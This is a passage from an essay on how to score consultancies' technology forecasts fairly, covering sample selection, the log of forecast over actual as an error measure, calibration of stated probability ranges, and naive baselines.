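To score consultancies fairly, researchers would have to choose the projections before looking at the outcomes. For example, they could score every technology projection that a group of firms published in 2015, including those for products that have since vanished. The sample would then not be skewed towards memorable failures, or towards technologies that survived, a bias that may have made energy experts look too pessimistic.

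Each projection would also need a date, a unit and a definition that someone can check. "Value by 2035" is hard to score because nobody publishes statistics on how much a single technology saves its users. Tonnes sold or revenue would be much easier. Where a firm projects only value, researchers could instead score the conditions the projection depends on, such as whether a machine of the required size exists.

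The usual percentage error is a poor measure because it can be much larger for a high forecast than for an equally wrong low one. Measured against actual sales, a forecast that is 100 times too high has an error of 9,900%, while one that is 100 times too low has an error of 99%. Taking the logarithm of forecast / actual makes the two errors equal in size and opposite in sign. The average of these logarithms shows whether a firm's projections tend to be too high or too low. Because high and low misses can cancel out in that average, the average of their sizes, ignoring the signs, is also needed to show how large the misses are.

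When a firm publishes a low, a medium and a high case without probabilities, no number of misses can show that its ranges were badly chosen. Suppose instead that a firm published 40 ranges and gave each an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 32 should contain it, and 26 or fewer would be strong evidence that the ranges were too narrow, assuming the outcomes are independent.

Other forecasters also leave probabilities out. Goodwin and colleagues write that companies rarely, if ever, produce full probability distributions for the adoption of new products, and that even ranges with a stated probability are rare in the research literature. Chapple blames the technology companies that buy forecasts, because they ask for a single confident number. He recommends scenarios instead, to help those companies prepare for several outcomes. But scenarios without probabilities would make it harder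 to check forecasters' accuracy. Forecasting firms could give each scenario a probability, as Karger and colleagues asked economists to do for AI.

An accuracy score means little without a simple forecast to compare it with. Open Philanthropy listed the lack of such a baseline among the main obstacles to judging old long-range forecasts. For new technologies, one candidate is "this market will not reach the predicted size on time". Applied to Schnaars and Berenson's sample, that rule would have been right more than three times out of four. A panel that doubts every new product can therefore have a good record without any skill. But the rule would also have rejected the forecasts for computers, and an investor who followed it could have missed a gain larger than all the losses it avoided.
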